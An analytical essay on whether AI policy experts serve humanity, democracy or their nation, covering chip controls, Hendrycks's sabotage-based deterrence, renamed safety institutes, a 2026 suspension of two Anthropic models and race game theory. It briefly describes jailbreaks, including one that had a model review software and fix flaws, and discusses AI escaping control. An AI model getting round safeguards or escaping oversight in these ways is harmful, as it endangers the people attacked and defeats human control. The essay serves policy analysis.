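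Recent history gives reason for caution. In early 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older. More than a year later, Anthropic still described a gap of at least several months, although America's advantage in chips had supposedly been growing. The company blames distillation, smuggling and the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and cites a prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers allegedly diverted to China.

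That explanation is plausible, and the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres suggests that the government believes part of it. But it makes the case for controls hard to test, because China falling behind would be taken as evidence that they work and China keeping up as evidence that they should be tighter. Amodei had also been more confident in 2025 that smuggling could be limited. He thought China could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion, and that officials were closing the loopholes.

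Anthropic's comparison of safety practices is easier to check. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a 2025 American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment of a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, found a similar weakness in April 2026.

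These findings are a good reason to prefer that American companies build the most dangerous systems first, but they provide little evidence about whether a close race makes developers careless. Chinese companies may publish fewer tests because nobody requires them to. If they were two years behind, they might publish just as few, and might even take more risks to catch up.

### A country, a form of government or humanity

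Amodei and Anthropic claim to be acting for everyone. Anthropic says that its mission is to ensure that humanity gets through the transition to powerful AI safely and that it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and "have no voice in the actions of their government". In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he says that he wants to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

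Chip controls can't neatly separate medical from military uses, because the same chips can run drug research and drone swarms. In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for AI as good as America's. A patient in Chengdu might miss a treatment because of a government she never chose. Amodei could reply that she would lose far more under a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. If he is right about the danger, that is a good cosmopolitan argument for the controls.

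Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as concern for everyone. In the same scenario, Chinese AI companies sell to almost nobody except a few autocracies. Anthropic thinks Beijing would otherwise gain influence over countries that rely on cheap Chinese AI, but in this scenario American companies also gain the customers. Under the entente, countries receive the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting the coalition. People in a country whose government preferred to stay neutral might have to wait, however badly they needed the help.

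It is also unclear whether the loyalty is to democracy or to the United States. If China became a democracy, someone loyal to democracy would stop trying to hold it back, while someone loyal to the United States might not. If Japan overtook the United States in AI, only the person loyal to the United States would have much reason to mind. And if the United States became a dictatorship, someone loyal to democracy would have to stop helping it lead.

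Amodei says he singles out China because no other country combines advanced AI, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance to the same degree. This suggests that his concern is democracy, and that he would change his mind if China's government changed. Anthropic's 2028 paper is more ambiguous. It switches freely between "democracies" and "America", and all the leading developers in its better scenario are American. The wording may reflect the audience, since Anthropic wrote the paper to persuade policymakers in Washington.

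The American government would have most of the power over a democratic lead in AI, whatever supporters of that lead intend. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply essential parts of the technology, but their governments don't decide who may use the resulting AI. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government could cut off a user in Amsterdam as easily as one in Shanghai, so allies that help America lead are trusting it to keep sharing access to its AI.

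### Limits on what democracies may do

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He compares democracies' use of AI to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses in defending democracies, so he asks for great caution and close oversight instead of a ban. He particularly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He would also support new civil liberties laws,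 perhaps even an amendment to the US Constitution.

In early 2026 the press reported a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over limits on how the department could use the company's models. The department reportedly wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

The dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's loyalties than its essays are, because refusing a government customer can be costly. The Decoder reports that the company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A company whose first loyalty was to the American government, or to that contract, would probably have given in. The evidence isn't conclusive, since $200 million is modest for a company of Anthropic's size and a principled stand may appeal to its staff and other customers. Critics cited by The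 Decoder also note that Anthropic works with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

Anthropic's position in the dispute doesn't show equal concern for everyone, however. A restriction on spying on Americans leaves the government free to spy on foreigners, and Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. He does propose an international taboo on the worst abuses and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity, which would protect people everywhere. But the limit that Anthropic reportedly defended at some loss to itself protects citizens from their own democratic government, which fits loyalty to democracy better than loyalty to the nation or to humanity.

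### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark argues that the entente would fail even if American security were all that mattered. If the West tries to win, he says, China will try too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an ordinary arms race. He expects developers to build AI as capable as people before anyone knows how to control it, and then both sides would lose, whichever built it first.

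Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control, and let companies sell it once it meets national safety standards. Developers of more powerful systems would first have to show that the chance of losing control was extremely low. Regulators already require something similar of nuclear power plants, whose estimated risk of a meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. They could then press other countries to follow.

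The best reply to Tegmark is that democracies can keep a lead without racing. In 2024, Amodei did want them to develop AI quickly. In his January 2026 essay, he proposes keeping the lead mainly by slowing China down, which would let democracies go more slowly themselves. He argues that if democracies stopped on their own, authoritarian states would carry on. In January he considered even a substantial slowdown of AI untenable, but by September he was calling for the industry to pace itself.

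This reply works only if Western developers slow down and the time they gain is enough to solve the problem of control. Amodei thinks safety research now has a good chance of succeeding in time, while Tegmark considered that highly unlikely if companies kept scaling up as fast as they could. So they differ mainly in a causal belief. To people who fear dictatorship more than extinction, Tegmark wrote in a reply to a commenter that building such AI would still be crazy without a convincing plan to control it. This is a good answer, because an AI that escapes American control won't protect anyone from the Chinese government.

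Tegmark's own plan has a weak point too. Another commenter asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate and rushed ahead. The commenter saw only two options, trying to get there first or hoping that China would change its mind. Tegmark believes this situation won't arise, because a government that understood the danger would not want to build something it couldn't control. That argument might persuade a well-informed Chinese leader, but it wouldn't stop one who believed, as Amodei does, that his own country's researchers could probably control it.

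### Mowshowitz on treating China as an adversary

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei that America should not sell China advanced chips, but he objects to how Amodei frames the policy. He doesn't believe an "aggressively adversarial framing" helps bring about good outcomes, and he complains that Amodei says too little about protecting anything except democracy. Robinson goes further in Current Affairs, seeing nationalism in Amodei's belief that China is an existential threat.

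Mowshowitz also questions why it should be worse for a government to use AI against other countries than against its own people. He says that countries have used almost every new technology to gain power over one another, and that whether this is bad depends on the countries. He thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

Amodei's defenders can accept that last point. They care about what a country would do with its power and whether anyone could stop it. American voters, judges and journalists can restrain a president, but nobody inside China can restrain the Communist Party in the same way. His defenders can also say that Amodei names the Chinese government because its surveillance is real, and that a vaguer warning would not have persuaded Congress to accept the cost of chip controls. Amodei says he has no animus toward China, and he warns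 about democracies in the same list.

But the restraints on an American president mainly protect Americans, since foreigners have no vote. Mowshowitz also worries that voters could lose their power. Governments have historically needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave the people some power over them. If AI can do all of that, he thinks the foundations of democracy will stop working by default, whether or not China is in the lead.

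## The case for AI safety as national security

The national-interest position is easier to argue than the case for a democratic lead. Its supporters only need to show what AI could do to their own citizens, while supporters of a democratic lead have to explain why foreigners should trust America with it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, stated the national-interest premise in February 2025 in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*: "The main job of any government is ensuring its citizens are safe and protected".

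A government taxes its citizens and makes them obey its laws, and in return it owes them protection that it doesn't owe to foreigners. An expert can advise it on that basis without thinking foreigners matter less, just as a defence lawyer can represent her clients without thinking only they deserve a fair trial. The case is also practical, because governments already have spies, biodefence laboratories and cybersecurity agencies, whereas nobody has yet built an institution that could protect humanity from AI.

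Four dangers dominate the case:

- **Cyberattacks.** AI that finds weaknesses in software could help attackers shut down a power grid or a hospital.
- **Biological weapons.** AI with expert knowledge of virology could guide a small group through work that only a few state laboratories could once do. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites reports on such weapons from two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND.
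- **Stolen models.** A foreign government that steals a model gets its dangerous abilities and can strip out the developer's safeguards.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system that escapes its developers could do as much damage at home as a foreign enemy.

A virus released abroad would still reach London, so the position leaves room for international agreements that protect people at home.

Security think tanks helped turn such worries into policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, WIRED traced the American chip controls of October 2022 to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global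 catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND. So some of the experts who advised officials on security had probably started out worrying about humanity as a whole.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The best-known security plan for advanced AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written by three Americans. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI all threaten national security, and proposes to meet these threats with deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

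Deterrence is the newest part of the plan. Hendrycks explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He imagines an AI system that can do AI research as well as the best people. He estimated that OpenAI had about 200 researchers at the time. It could run 100,000 copies of such a system, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and might reach superintelligence in about a year.

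Rival governments would have reason to fear a powerful AI whether or not its developer could control it. If the developer lost control, the AI could endanger every country. If the developer kept control, its government might use the AI to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles. The rivals could then no longer count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the threat of retaliation protects them now.

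Each country therefore has a reason to sabotage another's project before it succeeds. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to start its own project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack would have destroyed the attacker too.

Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or disabling the power plant that supplies a data centre, and missile strikes would be a last resort. Hendrycks wants countries to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a data centre doesn't leave a city without electricity. He thinks countries might eventually build superintelligence on terms their rivals could accept, such as a clear agreement to share the benefits.

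Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other reckless groups. Governments already restrict certain pathogens, chemicals and nuclear materials. Hendrycks wants them to track AI chips in a similar way, and he expects the United States and China to cooperate because neither would gain from terrorists with biological weapons. Competitiveness means staying strong in AI without racing to superintelligence. For the United States, this largely means making AI chips outside Taiwan. Hendrycks cites forecasters who put the chance that China will invade the island this decade at 20% or more. An invasion would wipe out America's advantage in chips.

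The strategy puts American security first but rejects the race that Aschenbrenner wanted. Hendrycks compares that plan to the Manhattan Project and thinks it would provoke China without giving America a reliable lead. He and his colleagues also warn that governments in a race may tolerate a risk of losing control of AI.

Whether deterrence would work is much less certain. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the argument rests on a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop one another from racing to superintelligence. Governments cannot count progress towards superintelligence as they counted each other's missiles during the Cold War, and satellites would not detect a software breakthrough. A government could therefore act too late to prevent superintelligence, or so early that it starts a war over a harmless project.

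Hendrycks replies that a project on this scale would be hard to hide. Satellites would spot the data centres, and he thinks China could easily read the internal messages of American AI companies. It's less clear that America could monitor Chinese companies as closely. A threat of sabotage can only deter a government that knows about it and believes it, and Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he wasn't describing how China's leaders currently thought.

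### Dan Hendrycks's change of vocabulary

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers and company heads, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Less than two years later, its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presented superintelligence as "inescapably a matter of national security". The op-ed version of the strategy in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, ends by describing how the strategy can help the United States.

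The interview mostly suggests that Hendrycks still wants to protect the same people and has only changed how he talks about it. He put the chance of a catastrophe or a very bad outcome "for all of us" at about 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier. He objected to a Manhattan Project partly because it might hasten humanity's demise. He also said he expected AI to alarm more decision-makers soon and wanted a plan to be available when it did.

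The plan is better evidence of loyalty than its vocabulary. MAIM applies to both sides, so a Chinese threat to sabotage a reckless American project helps keep the peace. Hendrycks also argues against trying to make American AI companies completely secure against Chinese spies. He thinks the effort would take years, drive out much of the companies' workforce and make the rivalry less stable. Someone who simply wanted America to win would be unlikely to give that advice.

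But a nationalist could accept the same bargain if the alternative looked worse for Americans. American presidents lived with the threat of Soviet missiles for decades without adopting cosmopolitan views. So the plan shows that Hendrycks fears an uncontrolled race more than he wants American dominance, but it doesn't show how he would weigh an American life against a Chinese one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, his organisation's advocacy arm, promises both American leadership and a good future for the world.

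Experts have an incentive to present AI safety as a matter of national security. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they attach the word "China" to it. An expert who wants safety tests for everyone's sake might therefore recommend them as a defence against Chinese hackers.

An adviser who is loyal to humanity but argues in terms of national security will sound exactly like a colleague who puts America first, until a case comes up in which America's interests differ from the world's. Suppose a company plans to sell a model abroad without the safeguards it gives American customers. The first adviser would object as strongly as she would if the buyers were American. Her colleague would object mainly if the danger could come back to the United States. Officials are easier to classify than advisers because their jobs require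 them to put their own country first, whatever they believe privately.

### How security language could change policy

The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the theory of securitisation in the 1990s. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with enough authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, called the referent object, and an audience accepts that claim. The audience will then tolerate measures it would normally resist, such as secrecy or orders without debate. Buzan and Wæver generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can debate them.

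By this definition, the 2023 extinction statement was as much an attempt to securitise AI as *Superintelligence Strategy* was. Both warn of a threat to survival, but the statement is concerned with humanity's survival and *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly with the state's. A president who thinks AI threatens the nation has an army and a customs service to respond with, while nobody commands either on behalf of humanity.

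Experts who use the language of national security can change policy without changing their own values. They may persuade a president that AI is a threat, but the president then decides how to respond, and may choose to build more AI faster.

### The renaming of the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, which gives some evidence on whether changing the language affects policy.

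Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the stated goal of exploring all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. It gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess advanced AI. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

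Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the narrower focus in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, saw the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of AI. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks with a speech that the American vice-president, JD Vance, had given in Paris that week, warning against too much caution about AI.

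The new name made little difference to official concern about loss of control. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain couldn't ignore them. He said other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. So people worried about unfair algorithms had more reason to complain than people worried about extinction. Kyle described the institute as protecting citizens of Britain and its allies, a group wider than one nation but much narrower than humanity.

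The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk quotes Lutnick's complaint that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also gave CAISI several security tasks.

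Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the renamed centre (CAISI) would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Loss of control fits badly under "demonstrable", because preparing for it means acting before anyone can demonstrate it. CAISI also had orders to defend American interests against burdensome regulation abroad, whereas the IDAIS scientists want governments to agree on more regulation.

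The British and American governments both moved from safety towards security, but only the British government clearly kept loss of control on its list of risks. The choice of words can't explain that difference. American policy had already changed with the new government. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, more than four months before his administration renamed the institute.

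### Lobbying with the race against China

AI companies were using the rivalry with China to influence policy years before 2025. Transformer gives many examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. He was testifying after a scandal over his company's handling of personal data.
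- In 2021 a national commission chaired by Schmidt and full of industry insiders recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill would let China take the lead. The bill would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release.
- In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Wang's company had received a $249 million defence deal in 2022.

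Schmidt and Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, are both on this list, which suggests that they have commercial or institutional reasons to present AI as a military matter. That doesn't make their strategy wrong, and the paper warns against racing to superintelligence, which would be unusual if its purpose were to promote a race. Hendrycks also has a tie to the industry, as an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

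Transformer accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. The article criticises a network tied to Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funded CSET and RAND. This makes the article somewhat more credible.

People use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for chip controls. Nvidia and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue for selling American technology widely, so that the world would depend on it. Opponents of the California bill used it to argue against safety tests, while Hendrycks wants companies to test their models for malicious uses. If nearly any policy can be presented as a way to beat China, the language of a race helps experts get heard more than it determines what they recommend.

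Framing AI safety as national security may still do harm abroad. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. One remark is thin evidence, but it describes the response we would expect from a security dilemma.

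### Weaker standards in the name of security

Two criticisms are harder to dismiss because they accept national security as a goal and argue that the race undermines it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Nuclear engineers set such thresholds during the Cold War, even though the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

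Chauncey Starr, who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power, helped found this kind of analysis. He recommended that nuclear power never expose a person to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that engineers aim for 1 in 100 million. In a country of 340 million people, that would mean at most 34,000 deaths a year and a target of three or four. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let the public and its representatives decide how much to accept.

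Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over both jobs. They say these groups borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering but drop the requirements that gave the terms their meaning. In engineering, a safety case has to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, so a developer can claim that it's safe without specifying a use. Khlaaf and West warn that armed forces that adopt such models to keep up with China may end up with weapons and infrastructure that fail or that adversaries can easily break into.

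This argument about military AI is serious, but it groups together experts who want very different things. Some companies want armed forces to adopt AI quickly. MIRI, which also talks about existential risk, wants to halt development, and the IDAIS signatories want strict limits.

Khlaaf and West regard existential risk as speculative and as an excuse for lower standards. But anyone who takes the risk seriously has a reason to raise standards. A 1% chance of human extinction over ten years gives each person roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it per year, which is ten times Starr's upper limit. To justify lower standards, an expert must also believe that falling behind China would be even more dangerous.

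That is the belief Abiri attacks. He calls it the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned Congress that America would otherwise lose the race to China, though the ban didn't pass. Abiri argues that the view depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | Abiri's reply |
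|---|---|
| A lead will last | The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months |
| Regulation slows innovation | Clear rules reduce uncertainty, and environmental standards didn't kill the car industry |
| Speed makes a country safer | Without oversight, AI makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely |

The figures in his first reply only run to early 2025, and test scores can be similar despite a large difference in computing power. The second reply relies heavily on environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a government delays the release of a model. The third is the strongest because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. If a terrorist uses an American model to make a virus, America's lead over China won't protect the victims. An expert who cares only about Americans could accept that argument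 in full.

### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Supporters of the national-interest position can reply that security powers also let a government stop a company quickly. In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. The order covered even the company's foreign employees. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026) reports that Lutnick sent the order to Amodei by letter, which is plausible because Lutnick also wrote the letter that later lifted the restrictions.

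According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic understood that the government had learnt of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix any flaws. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the government credited the discovery of the jailbreak to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. La Nouvelle Tribune says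 the vulnerability was in Mythos 5, but Anthropic and NDTV Profit say it was in Fable 5.

Anthropic objected that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyberattack abilities.

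On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls completely. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's conditions, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

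The episode is strong evidence that a government can restrain a leading AI company when it wants to. The government acted within days, without a treaty or new law, against a company with annualised revenue of $47 billion. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and no international body could have achieved either result.

The government's order to Anthropic is weaker evidence that security powers make AI safer. The government acted because of concerns about hacking, not loss of control, and the order, as Anthropic describes it, didn't stop the company from training more powerful models. Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after negotiations failed, so some people will suspect that the government acted out of a grudge. Altman supported extensive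 safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Rivalry with China also put pressure on the government to end the suspension. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned the suspension was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". An official who suspends a model for national security can restore it for the same reason, even if the model is still a danger to other countries.

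The order's terms show most clearly whom it was meant to protect. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a French hospital would have lost a tool for finding security flaws in its own software, even though an American criminal could still have used it to attack the hospital.

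## The case that one expert community can hold both loyalties

A cosmopolitan who thought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were dangerous could have supported suspending them, even though the American government acted to protect Americans. Experts often support the same policy for different reasons, and perhaps that is enough for one expert community. If people who care most about humanity, democracy or their own country all have good reasons to want dangerous AI tested and monitored, they can advise governments together without settling the question of loyalty.

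The philosopher John Rawls developed a demanding version of this idea in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. He argued that a society whose citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality could stay just and stable through an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons found in their own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives.

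Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other on those terms, and either side would have imposed its faith if it had grown strong enough. Rawls also gave the example of a treaty between two states with opposing aims. We can tell the two apart by asking whether people would keep the arrangement if their own side grew stronger.

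Experts can agree on a policy more easily than on whether their first loyalty is to humanity or the nation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in the 1990s that judges with incompatible theories of law often agree on who should win a case. Similarly, AI experts with different loyalties can agree that developers should test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. We can't infer from this that they would still agree if America pulled two years ahead of China and some of them no longer saw a need for restraint.

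An overlapping consensus on AI would need a principle as well as a list of measures. One candidate is that nobody should build an AI system they can't control. A cosmopolitan can accept this principle because such a system endangers everyone, a supporter of a democratic lead because the system couldn't be relied on to defend democracy, and an adviser who puts Americans first because the system could kill Americans. If sharing this principle is enough to meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community, all three can belong to the same one.

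### Why a race could endanger the country that starts it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that a state has selfish reasons not to race to superintelligence. They grant two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

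The first danger is war. Like Hendrycks, they expect China and Russia to fear for their nuclear deterrents, which would give both countries reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk in only three situations:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and America has no need to.
- America keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
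- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race is very close, and America has no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates another problem. China can keep up at less expense if it can steal the project's research, and it has more reason to attack if it can't.

Even if America avoids a war, it could still lose control of the system, and Katzke and Futerman think this is more likely if the system would provide a decisive advantage. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A sudden jump would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

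Even a controllable superintelligence might end American democracy. The company, project leader or officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. This risk should worry supporters of a democratic lead most, because they want the United States to win partly to preserve its democracy.

The argument depends on its assumptions, so an expert who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, like electricity, can reject both the case for racing and this reply to it. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general effort to stay ahead in technology, which they don't oppose. Two later papers continue this line of argument. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium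 on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts states in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if its rival did, and would race only because it expected the rival to. People who think a race is inevitable often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

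They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If we read their table in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, holding back is always the better choice, which contradicts their text. The numbers fit the text if we read them the other way round, which gives one state these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

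Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*. The state should therefore hold back if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone and winning, set here at 2. If winning were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth 12, racing would always be better and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who hopes that a victory for democracies would end the threat of dictatorship might well put winning above 10. Someone who expects it to bring war, an uncontrolled AI or a coup would put it far lower. So experts with different loyalties will agree on restraint only if they also share some beliefs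 about what winning would cause.

Katzke and Futerman give another example in which national and human interests conflict. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad will build superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%.

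Someone who thinks about humanity as a whole may disagree. Suppose also that Chinese developers would lose control one time in ten. Holding back then brings a 2% chance of human extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building brings a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, America should hold back.

Verification can remove this conflict without changing anyone's values. If inspections and satellites brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, even a purely self-interested state would hold back. This is the best argument for a community with mixed loyalties, because its members can work together on the practical problem of making cheating easy to detect.

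It is less clear whether they can solve it. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. But in *China is scared of AI*, Chan describes America's leading AI companies as intensely focused on using AI to build better AI. If one of them reaches superintelligence that way, the project may look like the development of its next product.

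### Safety talks without trust or a slowdown

Experts who don't believe in a treaty on superintelligence may still want to talk to China. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue this in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), first published in The Diplomat. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, they consider the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. Zhang and Du therefore look for cooperation that doesn't require either country to slow down.

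Some experts argue that America has a national security interest in safety cooperation with China even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own work. AI systems can now write and run code, obtain passwords and act on other computers. An attack by an AI system could spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains, and damage both America and China wherever it started. Each country therefore benefits if the other can contain an incident quickly.

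Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks the two countries can manage without trust, but she wants a more demanding pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Brakes would need verification, because each side would have to be confident that the other was stopping too. An agreement to warn each other about an escaped AI agent needs much less, because a country that receives a false warning loses little.

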